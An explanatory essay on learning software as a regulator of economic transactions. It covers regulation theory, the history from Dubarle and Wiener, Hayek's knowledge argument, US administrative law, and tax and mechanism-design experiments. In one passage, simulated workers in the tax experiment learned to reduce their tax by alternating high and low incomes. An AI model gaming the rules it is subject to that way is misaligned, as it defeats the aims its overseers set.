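# Should learning software regulate human transactions? The safety and ethical arguments

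## What does it mean for learning software to regulate human transactions?

Learning software is a computer program that engineers train on data or reward instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Governments and companies can use it to regulate transactions, meaning any exchange or transfer of economic value between people or organisations, such as sales, wages, loans, taxes and benefits. A program that applies, adjusts or writes the rules for other people's transactions is a machine regulator. Its job may be as small as flagging card payments for a bank clerk to review, or as large as working out a country's tax rates.

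In 1948, before learning software existed, a French friar wrote in a newspaper about a machine for governing. People still argue over whether to fear such a machine or its owners. Later writers coined the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions.

### The parts of regulation

Researchers commonly cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's 2017 account of algorithmic regulation. She defines regulation as any deliberate attempt to manage risk or change behaviour to achieve a goal the regulator has specified beforehand. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) restates its three parts: setting a standard, gathering information on how far people keep to it, and correcting behaviour that departs from it. A thermostat has the same parts (a chosen temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the boiler). Yeung built on the work of Julia Black, and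 the scheme comes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback.

A system that lacks one of the parts falls outside the definition. Two United Nations platforms that map haze pollution and cyclones do not regulate in Yeung's sense, because they gather information but neither recommend nor carry out decisions. A private company can regulate as fully as a state. Ulbricht and Yeung report a study that found all three parts in the Uber app. Uber publicly stresses its drivers' independence, but the app measures their compliance so closely, and the threat of exclusion from the platform is so constant, that disobedience is almost impossible in practice.

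In a hypothetical but typical online marketplace, strangers sell one another used cameras. The company that runs it sets a standard that fewer than 2 percent of a seller's orders should end in a dispute. It gathers information from delivery scans, complaints and refunds. It changes behaviour by taking a 10 percent commission on each sale, holding the buyer's money until the camera arrives, and suspending sellers' accounts, which can put a small trader out of business.

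Each of the three parts can take two forms, which gives the eight kinds of system in Yeung's taxonomy. The standard can be fixed or change as data come in. The monitoring can look at what a seller did or predict what she will do. The system can apply the sanction automatically or only recommend it.

Ulbricht and Yeung discuss Bellanova and de Goede's study of air-passenger records and bank-transfer tracking. Bellanova and de Goede object that the goal does not always come first, because security agencies often start without a clear one and reshape it as they go. The camera company may be no clearer about what it means by "a healthy market". People can run an office for years with a goal that vague, but engineers need a number to train software.

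### Written programs and trained ones

Software that doesn't learn has helped to regulate transactions for decades. *Regulation and Policy* (Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues, 2021) describes expert systems that had some success with tax and social security rules. Specialists wrote down the rules of a field, and a reasoning program applied them to each case. Such a system contains only what its makers put in, and it usually changes only when they change it. These systems mostly disappointed outside a few narrow fields, because much of what a specialist knows is tacit and hard to write down.

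With machine learning, engineers supply a method for finding patterns in data. In supervised learning, the data are past cases with the answers attached. The marketplace could feed in 100,000 old orders, each with a record of whether staff held the payment, and training would build a model that gives a new order the answer that similar old orders received. In reinforcement learning, the software acts, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts to score higher. Micklitz and colleagues note that this can require the software to experiment by trying an action at random to see whether it works better. In the marketplace, some seller would then have to pay a commission chosen at random.

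Training maximizes or minimizes the score, which engineers call the objective function. A policy π maps each situation s to a decision π(s). Training searches for the policy with the best average score, and the result is called the learned policy.

The objective function shapes the policy. Suppose it counts only the company's own money. An order is worth 100 dollars, the company must refund the buyer in full if it has already paid a fraudulent seller, and holding a payment costs 2 dollars in staff time. If p is the probability of fraud, releasing the payment costs 100p dollars on average, so the best policy is to hold the payment whenever p exceeds 0.02. If the objective also counts 5 dollars for the harm that a delay does to the seller, holding costs 7 dollars and the threshold rises to 0.07. A model trained on old records could learn a threshold near either value without a programmer setting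 it, but someone still chose what the objective counts. Ulbricht and Yeung describe systems of this sort as dynamic in form and rigid, though programmable, in purpose.

Engineers can also rule out some behaviour. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) used chess to distinguish preferences, which are built-in tendencies that admit exceptions, from constraints, which learning cannot alter. If the rules of chess were not constraints, a learning machine might turn, without notice, into a machine for some other task. In the marketplace, a 15 percent ceiling on commission would be a constraint, and training could move the commission anywhere below it.

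### Four powers and three modes

The company can delegate regulation to software at four levels: applying a rule, setting the numbers in it, writing it, and choosing its aim. The phrase "the machine regulates" could describe any of these, so readers learn very little from it about how much power the company has given the software.

The most limited way for software to regulate transactions is to apply a rule that people wrote. For example, staff write that payment on any suspicious order waits fourteen days, and the software decides which orders are suspicious. Even this requires judgment. The legal theorist H. L. A. Hart held that nobody can write rules whose application never calls for a further choice. Micklitz and colleagues add that in common-law countries applying a norm can't be separated from creating one, because judges refine the law as they interpret it. Similarly, once the software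 has sorted a million orders, its learned policy determines what "suspicious" means.

Suppose next that the company's staff decide there will be a commission, a waiting period and a limit on disputes, but let the software pick the figures. It charges 8 percent on tripods and 13 percent on lenses this week, and makes one seller wait three days and another ten. A seller can still read the form of the rule, though she may not be able to predict her own bill.

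If the software writes the rule, staff specify only an objective, such as the yearly value of completed sales minus refunds, and any constraints. The software might drop payment holds and demand a deposit from newcomers, or tie commission to how fast a seller answers messages. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) draw the corresponding distinction in American public administration between deciding single cases, which they call "adjudicating by algorithm", and making general rules, which they call "rulemaking by robot". In a summary for a law blog at the University of Oxford (2017), they argue that officials could lawfully defend a machine-made rule by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective function relevant to policy. They add that the basic terms of that function would always remain open to disclosure. On their view, officials still have to state and defend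 the aim when software has found the means.

If the software also chose the aim, it would decide whether the marketplace exists mainly for buyers' safety, sellers' income or the owner's profit, and how much of one to give up for another. It is hard to say what handing over this choice completely would look like, since training cannot start without an objective function. More plausibly, the owner would set a vaguer aim, such as users' satisfaction over ten years, and leave the software to specify the rest.

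The powers need not travel together. Software could draw up a fee schedule that clerks then apply by hand.

The software can use any of its powers in one of three ways. As an adviser, it recommends suspending a seller, who keeps trading until an employee acts. As a decider with human override, it suspends the seller immediately, and an employee can restore the account. As the sole decider, it suspends the seller and no employee can reverse the decision. In practice, the first two differ when a busy employee does nothing, because the seller keeps trading under the first and stays suspended under the second.

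Software's advice can affect people before anyone acts on it. Bellanova and de Goede describe security systems that flag people for closer scrutiny by human officers. The officers do not intend this scrutiny as a punishment, but the people flagged find it inconvenient and worrying. The two researchers place flagging midway between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. Similarly, a flag that sends an order to manual review delays the seller's payment.

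Four powers in three modes make twelve arrangements, and the same short description can fit all of them. An owner who says that software runs the fees could mean that an analyst reads a suggested rate every Monday and enters it, or that rates change by the minute and nobody can stop them. The distinction matters for the arguments on both sides. Evidence that software sorts suspicious orders quickly and consistently does not support letting it choose the aim, and an objection to machines that choose aims does not apply when an analyst enters a suggested rate.

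### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

The debate goes back to 1948. On 28 December that year, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed Wiener's new book *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper Le Monde. The headline referred to a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first articles on the new calculating machines in the general press, and notes that almost no true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France. Johnson (2014), in *‘French’ Cybernetics*, cites it as an example of popular French writing on cybernetics, whose main theme was the replacement of people by machines.

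Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and the market, combine them with average human psychology, and work out the most probable course of events. He likened human affairs to the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed. The machine would make the State the best-informed player in every game. The State could then, without using violence, offer any other player a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

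Dubarle also saw why this might fail. In human games the rules change as the players react to results, and he cited the Gallup Poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought prediction could stay stable only if the mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or if people had enough good will to leave their decisions to a few who held arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state built on such terms, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He was less alarmed by September 1950, when, according to Triclot, he wrote in the review Esprit that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

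Wiener quoted the 1948 review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and in the revised edition of 1954 he shared its alarm, but for a different reason. The governing machine was far too crude, he wrote, to take control of humanity by itself. Its real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might also govern without the machine, through political techniques just as narrow and indifferent to human possibility. He thought something like this was already happening in Washington and Moscow, where planners had adopted the theory of games and formed a sort of governing machine made up of a technique and a machine-like group of men.

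The reassuring half of that answer has held up less well than the other. It rested on a weakness of the machines of the day, which could not yet take into account the vast range of probability in human life, and Wiener wrote only that this weakness "saves us so far". Learning software has since partly overcome it. Micklitz and colleagues describe programs that predict the outcomes of alternative courses of action and correct the predictions as new evidence arrives. This does not show that such programs could take control of anyone, but machines are no longer so crude that the possibility can be ruled out as plainly as it could in 1954. By 1960 Wiener was also warning of another hazard, the machine that follows its instructions to the letter.

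His warning about people did not depend on how intelligent the machine was. The camera company sees every seller's sales, refunds and reaction to each change of commission, while a seller sees only her own, so the company can set each commission just below the point at which the seller would leave. She must either pay it or leave, which is Dubarle's dilemma on a small scale. The software only sets the commission to serve an aim that the company chose.

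## Why would anyone hand regulation to a machine?

The owner of the camera marketplace might let software set commissions just to get more money out of sellers. But a fair-minded owner, or a public agency with no profit to make, could have other reasons to use it. Software is fast, treats like cases alike, can't be bribed, and adjusts to new evidence. Its defenders add that critics compare it with idealized officials rather than real ones. The strength of these reasons depends partly on whether any central authority can know enough to set prices, which economists have long disputed.

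### Speed and scale

Software agents now trade faster than people can watch. If a fraud takes two seconds and a clerk needs two minutes to read an order, the clerk can only respond after it is over. The argument for automated regulation has three premises: some transactions are too fast or too numerous for people to supervise, the harm happens before anyone can review it, and software can act in time.

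Coglianese and Lehr apply this to the American stock exchanges, where rules called circuit breakers halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. They suggest that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, may find it useful or even necessary to replace these rigid rules with ones that adjust in real time. They see a simple precedent in Los Angeles, where a learning system controls the traffic lights. Each light is a rule for the drivers facing it, and no official can really explain why a given light turned red when it did.

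Speed also weakens human control. Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to monitor such a system as it runs, and may only be able to disable or change it afterwards. Traders can lose a lot of money before then. Speed is also a reason for automation in general, not specifically for learning software. An ordinary circuit breaker instantly applies a written rule, and a regulator could also slow the market by making every order wait a second. The argument for learning software therefore also depends on no fixed rule working nearly as well.

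### Like cases and unlike decisions

People in the same situation should get the same treatment, but human decision makers often treat them differently. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe a test in which several underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. At that difference, one underwriter might set a premium of 9,500 dollars and another 16,700. The book calls this scatter noise, to distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction.

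Judges show something similar when deciding how much error the law will tolerate. In the American cases that Coglianese and Lehr collect, one court called an 18.96 percent error rate a "slight" risk, while an opinion in another case called 11.67 percent a "high risk of error". This is weaker evidence than the insurance test because the cases involved different programmes and different stakes.

A program with a fixed policy gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, even when that answer is wrong. When underwriters' premiums vary around the right one, some customers pay too much and others too little, but when software overprices a type of customer, every customer of that type pays too much. Some of the variation among officials may also come from facts missing from the file. *Should Robots Make Law?*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that David Robinson, co-founder of the consulting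 firm Upturn, said at a 2017 workshop that automated decisions may be more rigid and less just, because programs apply very specific rules everywhere while the law often applies flexible ones case by case.

Software that keeps learning also loses some of its consistency. If the marketplace retrains its model on the first of each month, two identical sellers can get different answers on 31 March and 1 April.

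### Bribes and favours

A clerk who can release a payment can take a bribe to do so. Software has no bank account and no relatives who could benefit, so a dishonest seller has nothing to offer it. The Albanian government appealed to this idea in 2025 when it appointed a virtual minister for public procurement. Coglianese and Lehr apply similar reasoning to US law. The Supreme Court once described giving lawmaking power to private parties as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr argue that it is obnoxious because private parties are self-interested, whereas an algorithm optimises whatever the people deploying it specify.

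Those people then face the temptation instead. They can often choose how many false alarms to accept for each missed case, and Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that an agency could use this choice to bias the results deliberately. In the marketplace, an established dealer could pay an engineer to make newcomers look risky. Bribing the engineer might cost more than bribing a clerk, but it would affect every newcomer's orders. But an auditor can rerun a program on old cases, which she can't do with a clerk's judgment.

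So the argument works well against petty corruption by front-line officials, but much less well against corruption by the people who build or own the system. The legal version also assumes that authorised government officials write the specification, so it does not apply to sellers regulated by a company that earns commission on their sales.

### New evidence

Fraudsters can change their methods in a week, but an American agency must usually publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a rule. Learning software can look for new patterns whenever new data arrive, which is an advantage when conditions change quickly and outdated rules do harm.

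But finding a pattern doesn't show what a new rule would do. Suppose sellers who answer messages after midnight have more disputes. The software can use that to predict disputes, but a ban on answering after midnight might not prevent any. Coglianese and Lehr stress that the case for a rule depends on the effects it would cause, while machine learning by itself only predicts, using data from before the rule existed.

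To get around this, they imagine the federal workplace safety agency simulating employers who each try to maximise profit. Officials draft several regulations, and the simulated employers learn how best to respond to each one. A simulated agency then picks the regulation whose results score highest on an objective function that the real agency has chosen.

The method needs good prior knowledge of how the modelled world works. Researchers have used a similar method to study how a hospital should move infectious patients, where they knew who the actors were and roughly how the disease spread. Coglianese and Lehr doubt that regulators often know as much about complex financial instruments or advanced industrial operations.

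Frequent changes also make planning harder. A seller who buys thirty lenses expecting an 8 percent commission may lose money if the software raises it to 13 percent before she sells them.

### Hayek's tin and Lange's computer

A regulator that adapts still has to find out what has changed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, written against central planning of production, Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority can do this for a whole economy. Information about resources and preferences is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. He granted that a mind with all of this information would face only a problem of logic.

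Much of the knowledge a planner would need is what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone tomorrow. Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.

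Prices get around the problem. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users economise or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the change spreads through the economy. Most of the people who adjust never learn which event caused it, and they don't need to. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who knows his own circumstances and learns from prices the little he needs to know about everyone else's.

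Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, proposed in the 1930s that a planning office could imitate the market. It would start from any set of prices, raise the price of whatever was short, lower the price of whatever was in surplus, and repeat. The planner is looking for a list of prices p at which demand equals supply for every good i, or Dᵢ(p) = Sᵢ(p). Opponents objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice.

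In a later reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange said that a computer could now solve them in less than a second. He regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow, prone to swings, and liable to enrich some people and impoverish others in the process of reaching a solution. He did not propose to abolish it. He thought that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that a computer's forecasts of what consumers would buy would still have to be checked against what happened in the market.

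Lange's reply deals with the calculation, but Hayek's 1945 essay was mainly about the inputs. Hayek had already allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the market's solution. A planner needs to know Dᵢ and Sᵢ before solving anything, and a faster computer does not supply them. Still, *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) returns to whether anyone can solve millions of planning equations, and also examines how much information prices lose.

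Learning from transaction data weakens Hayek's case in two ways. The marketplace records every order's photographs, description, location, time and price, so it has far less need to lump unlike things together, and it can estimate demand from those records without anyone writing an equation. The software can also pick up some of the tacit knowledge that older expert systems couldn't capture. A dealer may be unable to explain how he recognises a good lens, but he bids more for it, and a model trained on thousands of such bids can acquire part of his skill.

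But the dealer's knowledge enters the data only when he acts on it. He may have noticed fungus inside a lens this morning, or heard that a photography course will open nearby next week, and past orders reflect neither fact. He may also prefer to keep what he knows to himself. If sellers find out that the software charges more to those who can afford more, they have a reason to appear poorer than they are.

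The data also exist only because people trade freely. Suppose the software fixes the price of a lens at 200 dollars, and forty sell in a day. If buyers and sellers had set their own prices, some buyers might have paid 260 and some sellers might have accepted 150, and the company would have learned how much the lens was worth to each. With a fixed price, it learns only that forty sold at 200 dollars. It could count the people who searched for the lens and couldn't get one, but it still wouldn't know what they would have paid. It could try different prices at random and watch the response, but that works only if people are free to refuse, so the company would still be running a market.

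This counts most strongly against a machine that sets every price. A machine that sets a commission or a tax, or a redistribution rule like those software has designed in experiments, leaves people to bargain over everything else, and their bargains keep producing the information the machine needs.

### Real officials

Defenders of machine regulators often complain that critics hold software to a standard no official meets. Somebody has to decide whether to suspend a seller or stop a benefit, they argue, so software should be judged against the people who make those decisions now. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, describe public administration as prone to well-documented errors and biases in both individual thinking and group decisions, which have sometimes led to major tragedies. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that using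 learning software responsibly might even improve government's expertise and democratic accountability.

At the workshop that The Regulatory Review covered, John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied the same comparison to secrecy, using a standard puzzle in ethics. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, but would not push someone in front of the train to save the same five. He suggested that these answers come from unconscious rules that are as hard to inspect as a complex program.

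The comparison is sound within limits, but it has to be realistic about both officials and software. "Responsible use" describes software at its best, and agencies also buy bad software and neglect it. The software is also not independent of the officials it would replace. Robinson pointed out that a program trained on records from a time when minorities were treated unfairly can repeat that discrimination.

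The comparison also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Suppose that, over the same 10,000 orders, the marketplace's staff wrongly hold 200 honest payments and miss 100 frauds, while the software wrongly holds 260 and misses 20. The software makes fewer errors, 280 against 300. But if a wrongful hold is one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud, the staff do better, with a weighted total of 400 against 410. Somebody has to choose that weight before anyone can say which does better. The company could also keep its staff and give them the software's advice, which might work better than either alone.

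### The legal defence in *Regulating by Robot*

American administrative law assumes that people make the government's decisions. Coglianese and Lehr ask whether agencies could let software make some of them, and consider objections based on delegation, fair procedure, discrimination and transparency. They conclude that none of these objections rules out the practice in general.

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may delegate authority to agencies only under an "intelligible principle". Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest, so Coglianese and Lehr think that a precise objective function should easily pass. They add that officials keep ultimate control, and compare the software to a measuring instrument. In one case a court let the communications regulator rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences, because the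 regulator still decided which patterns of station ownership served the public. The comparison seems weaker when software picks the rule, since a thermometer only measures the temperature of stored fish, while officials set the temperature required.

Congress must also have allowed the agency to use software this way. Mikhail speculated that courts might hold that it hadn't. Coglianese and Lehr expected judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, though they warned that this might change. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

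Coglianese and Lehr use the comparative argument to address fair procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Software may reduce errors and costs. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, under a system in which appeals reversed 3.3 percent of decisions. But many people who suffer a mistake never appeal, so a reversal rate is not the same as a program's error rate. Coglianese and Lehr therefore suggest a trial period with a delay between the software's decision and its effect, so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can see how often the software was wrong.

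They also admit that an earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), may still rule out software for state welfare benefits, because it gave recipients the right to appear before the official who decides. And they admit that few claimants or their lawyers could find the flaw in a statistical model, so agencies may need neutral experts to examine it.

To prove that a policy violates equal protection, a challenger must show an intent to discriminate, not just that the policy burdens one race more than another. Coglianese and Lehr, in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, note that courts will often be unable to infer such intent because learning software is opaque. Critics at the workshop saw this as a problem and asked how a victim could prove intent if nobody knows which variables drove a decision. The opacity may protect the agency in court and leave the person harmed without a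 remedy. Coglianese and Lehr still say that agencies should reduce unequal effects even where the law doesn't force them to.

Agencies must also give reasons. Coglianese and Lehr think it would be enough to disclose the objective, the general method and the input variables, because courts usually defer to agencies on complex technical analysis. If a contractor kept its exact method as a trade secret, the public would know why the agency adopted a rule but not fully how the software arrived at it. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, objected that officials themselves may not know which factors the software has used. Robinson was more hopeful about checking whether a system works correctly without seeing its whole formula, but he worried that lawyers and policymakers feel unable to question numbers. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018)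 maintains that agencies can meet legal and public demands for transparency, and that technical progress will make the software easier to explain.

Even if the defence succeeds completely, it shows only that American agencies may legally use such software. The defence itself states plainly that a lawful use can still be a bad one.

### How much power the arguments support

The arguments from speed, consistency and bribery mostly support letting software apply rules. They also support letting it set numbers where conditions change by the second, as on a stock exchange, or where people price the same case very differently, as the underwriters did. They give little support to letting it write rules, because few rules need to be written that quickly, and anyone willing to pay for a favourable rule could instead pay whoever specifies the software's objective.

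The argument from new evidence is strongest for setting numbers, within the limits Hayek's argument imposes. It applies to writing rules only where regulators understand the activity well enough to simulate it. Even then, in the scheme Coglianese and Lehr describe, people draft the candidate rules and the software picks one. They expect the most consequential decisions to be hard to automate, because nobody can reduce the value judgments involved to a formula.

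None of the arguments gives much support to letting software choose the aim. The comparative argument needs an agreed measure of success, which two people lack if they disagree about whether the marketplace exists for buyers or for sellers. The legal defence counts against doing so, since it relies on officials setting the aim and remaining responsible for it.

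## What happened when machines designed economic rules in experiments?

Since about 2020, several research teams have let learning software design taxes or rules for sharing money, and observed how simulated people or paid volunteers behaved under them. The research belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which researchers start from a desired outcome and look for rules that lead to it. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines payments and allocations based on what people do or report.

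In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays what she bid, she has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to her. If she pays only the second-highest bid, a rational bidder does best by bidding exactly what it is worth to her. Economists worked out simple mechanisms like these by hand, but the mathematics soon becomes too hard for more complex ones. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, report that economists found the most profitable auction for a single item more than forty years ago, yet have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items. A neural network, which is a program made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted during training, has since recovered the known solutions and raised more revenue than earlier designs in cases where nobody knows the best one.

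Taxes are harder still, because people decide how much to work after they see the rates.

### A tax planner and four simulated workers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a small economy inside a computer game. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone from a map, trade them, and build houses. A house earns between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Effort lowers a worker's utility, and each extra coin adds less utility than the one before, so at some point another house isn't worth building. Without taxes, the workers developed a division of labour that nobody had programmed, in which the two least skilled gathered and sold materials while the most skilled bought materials and built houses.

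A fifth program, the planner, sets an income tax. The researchers fixed the tax's form in advance. They copied its seven income brackets from the US federal tax and specified that the revenue be split equally among the workers, so the planner chooses only the seven rates. Its inputs include each worker's income and possessions but not skill or effort, which a real tax office can't observe either.

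The planner's objective function is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. Suppose four workers would have 40, 20, 20 and 20 coins without tax. Equality is then 0.8 and the product is 80. If a tax leaves them with 26, 21, 21 and 21, the total falls from 100 to 89, but equality rises to about 0.94 and the product rises to 84.

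The best tax depends on how people respond to it, and their response depends on the tax, so Zheng and colleagues had both the workers and the planner learn. The workers first trained without taxes so they could learn by trial and error how to earn. Then the team switched on the planner. Each game had ten tax periods. The planner announced its rates at the start of each period, the workers gathered, traded and built, and at the end they paid their tax and received their shares of the revenue. After each stretch of play, training adjusted the workers' behaviour towards whatever had left them individually better off, and the planner's choices towards whatever had raised its score. The researchers call the workers' learning the inner loop and the planner's the outer loop, although both ran at the same time.

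This made training unstable. An untrained planner picks tax rates almost at random, and a worker that loses most of its income to tax may learn that building never pays. The team therefore capped rates at 10 percent when taxes began and gradually raised the cap to 100 percent.

After training, the planner scored 16 percent higher than the best alternative, a formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001. Compared with no tax, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. The US federal rates of 2018 did worse than Saez's formula.

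Saez's formula gives the best tax rate on the next coin that someone with income z earns:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z))

G(z) is the weight that society puts on extra money for people earning more than z. α(z) depends on how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more, and e(z) measures how strongly people's income responds to tax. If G is 0.4, α is 1.5 and e is 0.5, the rate is 44 percent. If e is 0.25 instead, the rate rises to 62 percent. A government that uses the formula therefore has to know e, which economists find very hard to measure. The planner didn't need to estimate e because it could try thousands of tax rates and record the results, which no finance ministry can do.

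The comparison favoured the planner in one respect, because Zheng and colleagues trained it on the measure they used to rank the systems, equality times productivity, whereas Saez's formula maximises a different one. They gave the formula weights that favour low earners because they found that this tended to raise equality times productivity too. The formula also applies to an economy with a single tax period, so the team had to adapt it to ten. Some of the 16 percent may come from these differences.

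Still, trade within the simulation may help explain the gain. Under Saez's rates, the most skilled builder gathered more of its own wood and stone and bought less from the others, so they earned less from trade. Under the planner's rates, there was more trade, and the low-skilled workers gained from their sales as well as from their shares of the tax. The simulated workers also learned to reduce their tax by alternating high and low incomes, though the planner kept its lead.

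It would be hard to persuade voters to accept the tax rates. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the rates exceeded 50 percent at every income level and reached 80 percent for some people on lower incomes. Low earners gained only because they received more in shared revenue than they had paid in tax.

The planner may also have been more complex than the problem required. In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues replaced all the planner's information about the economy with a row of ones and retrained it, and it performed just as well. They ran this test only three times, but the result suggests that a fixed table of rates is enough in this small economy, and that learning software is useful for finding the table rather than for adjusting it afterwards.

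### The same taxes with people

Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They played five-minute games in groups of four, controlling the workers, and earned 5 dollars plus a bonus of up to 10 dollars based on their results. Participants played under no tax, the US rates, Saez's rates and a schedule from the planner, in random order.

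The 16 percent lead did not reappear. On equality times productivity, the planner's schedule did about as well as Saez's and was statistically significantly better only than no tax. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the welfare of players with less money, it did significantly better than all three alternatives, so how it compares with them depends on the measure one chooses.

Human players often blocked one another's way to the wood and stone or trapped one another in corners, which the simulated workers had learned not to do. People also earned less than the simulated workers, so the team divided the bracket limits by three.

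The test with people left out trading because the researchers found no trading screen that people could use well enough, after trying several. Trade was one of the ways the planner's taxes had raised equality in the simulation, so the test could not check that effect. The researchers also used one fixed tax schedule, which they had selected from the simulations and named "Camelback" after its shape, so they did not test a planner that changes its rates as it goes.

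The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They said some players had lost their connection or hardly moved, which is plausible. But productivity is one of the two things the score measures, and a tax that made people give up could also have caused such low output.

The researchers found the results encouraging for the method but said explicitly that they did not endorse the tax schedule for use in a real economy.

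### Four players and a shared fund

In the tax game, the researchers chose what the planner should maximise. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried training a planner to win votes instead. Their paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), uses a four-player investment game. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a mechanism divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins a round. The other three receive equal endowments of between 2 and 10 coins, depending on the group.

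The team compared the planner with three rules taken from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally among the four players. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's payment on the fraction of their endowment they gave.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the players contribute 5, 4, 4 and 4. Their 17 coins grow to 27.2. The richest player gave half of what she had and the others gave everything, so payment relative to means divides the fund in the proportions 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Each player who gave everything receives 27.2 divided by 3.5, or about 7.8 coins, and the richest player receives half that.

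| Rule | Payout to the richest player | Her total, with the 5 coins she kept | Payout to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Payment by contribution | 8 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Payment relative to means | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who gave it gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4. She does better by keeping the coin and still taking her share of what the others contribute. In the experiments, contributions under equal shares fell from round to round. Payment by contribution removes that temptation but leaves the rich player as far ahead as before.

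Payment relative to means helps the poorer players but discourages the rich one. In the example, she ends with 8.9 coins, and she could have had 10 by giving nothing. Even if every player gave everything, she would get back only 8.8. Koster and colleagues found that the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

### A rule trained on votes

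Training a planner on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team first collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game and trained neural networks to imitate the players. These virtual players also voted, and were more likely to vote for a rule the more they earned under it relative to their endowment.

The planner used the endowments and contributions in the current round to set each player's share of the fund. It could do this in almost any way, so in this experiment the software wrote the rule. Over about ten million simulated games, it was trained to win votes against the rule of payment relative to means, which had done best when virtual players voted on the three standard rules and a range of blends of them. The team then tested the planner's rule on real people, used their games to improve the virtual players, and repeated the cycle.

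In the main test, 2,508 new participants each played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the three other rules. They then voted on which rule to play again for more money. The learned rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against payment by contribution, and 54.5 percent against payment relative to means.

The learned rule's narrowest win is the most informative, because it came against the strongest alternative, payment relative to means. The size of the win depended on the endowments. When all four players received the same amount, the learned rule took 64.5 percent of the vote. Under the greatest inequality it took 47.4 percent, which was not statistically different from an even split, so software trained on millions of games did no better there than a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

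The learned rule resembled payment relative to means, but it penalized a player who gave less than about half her endowment by returning almost nothing to her. If the rich player in the example had given 2 coins instead of 5, payment relative to means would still have returned 1.4 coins to her, whereas under the learned rule she could have expected close to zero. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of game like a rule that takes account of unequal starting points and punishes those who live off others' contributions.

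The researchers could describe the rule in such simple terms because they had deliberately limited the software. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so the whole rule fits on a chart with the rich player's contribution on one axis and the other players' contributions on the second.

To test how much the imitation of real people mattered, the team trained a second planner on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid almost everything to the three poorer players, the majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. Among 736 new participants, 57.2 percent preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. This result also raises concern about the tax planner, which Zheng and colleagues had trained entirely on workers who maximise their own welfare.

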